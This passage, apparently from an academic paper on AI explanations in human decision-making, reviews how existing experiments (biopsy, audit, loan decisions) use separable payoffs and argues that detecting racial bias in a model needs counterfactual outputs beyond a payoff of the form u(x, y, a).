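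None of these studies varies whether the payoff is separable, so none tests Yang and colleagues' theorems. Participants also judged individual cases or pairs of borrowers instead of choosing one action for a whole population.

Most of the payoffs were separable, because a payoff that depends only on the action and a yes-or-no state is always linear in the state. The biopsy, the reviews, the audit and Chan's prediction task all have payoffs of this kind. *Explanations are a Means to an End* mentions that doctors penalise a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients, which would make the payoff input-weighted, but none of its experiments pays people this way. The meta-analyses compare tasks, participants and types of AI, but not forms of payoff.

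The loan experiment comes closest to a payoff that depends on inputs and outputs together. But a participant who valued a loan more when it went to a woman or a non-white borrower wouldn't have needed an explanation, because the applicants' race and gender were already on the screen. The explanation changed decisions by showing how the AI had used those details. Whether a model penalises someone for their race depends on its outputs at two inputs: the score it gave that person and the score it would have given the same person with a different race. A payoff of the form u(x, y, a), separable or not, includes only the output at the input that occurs.
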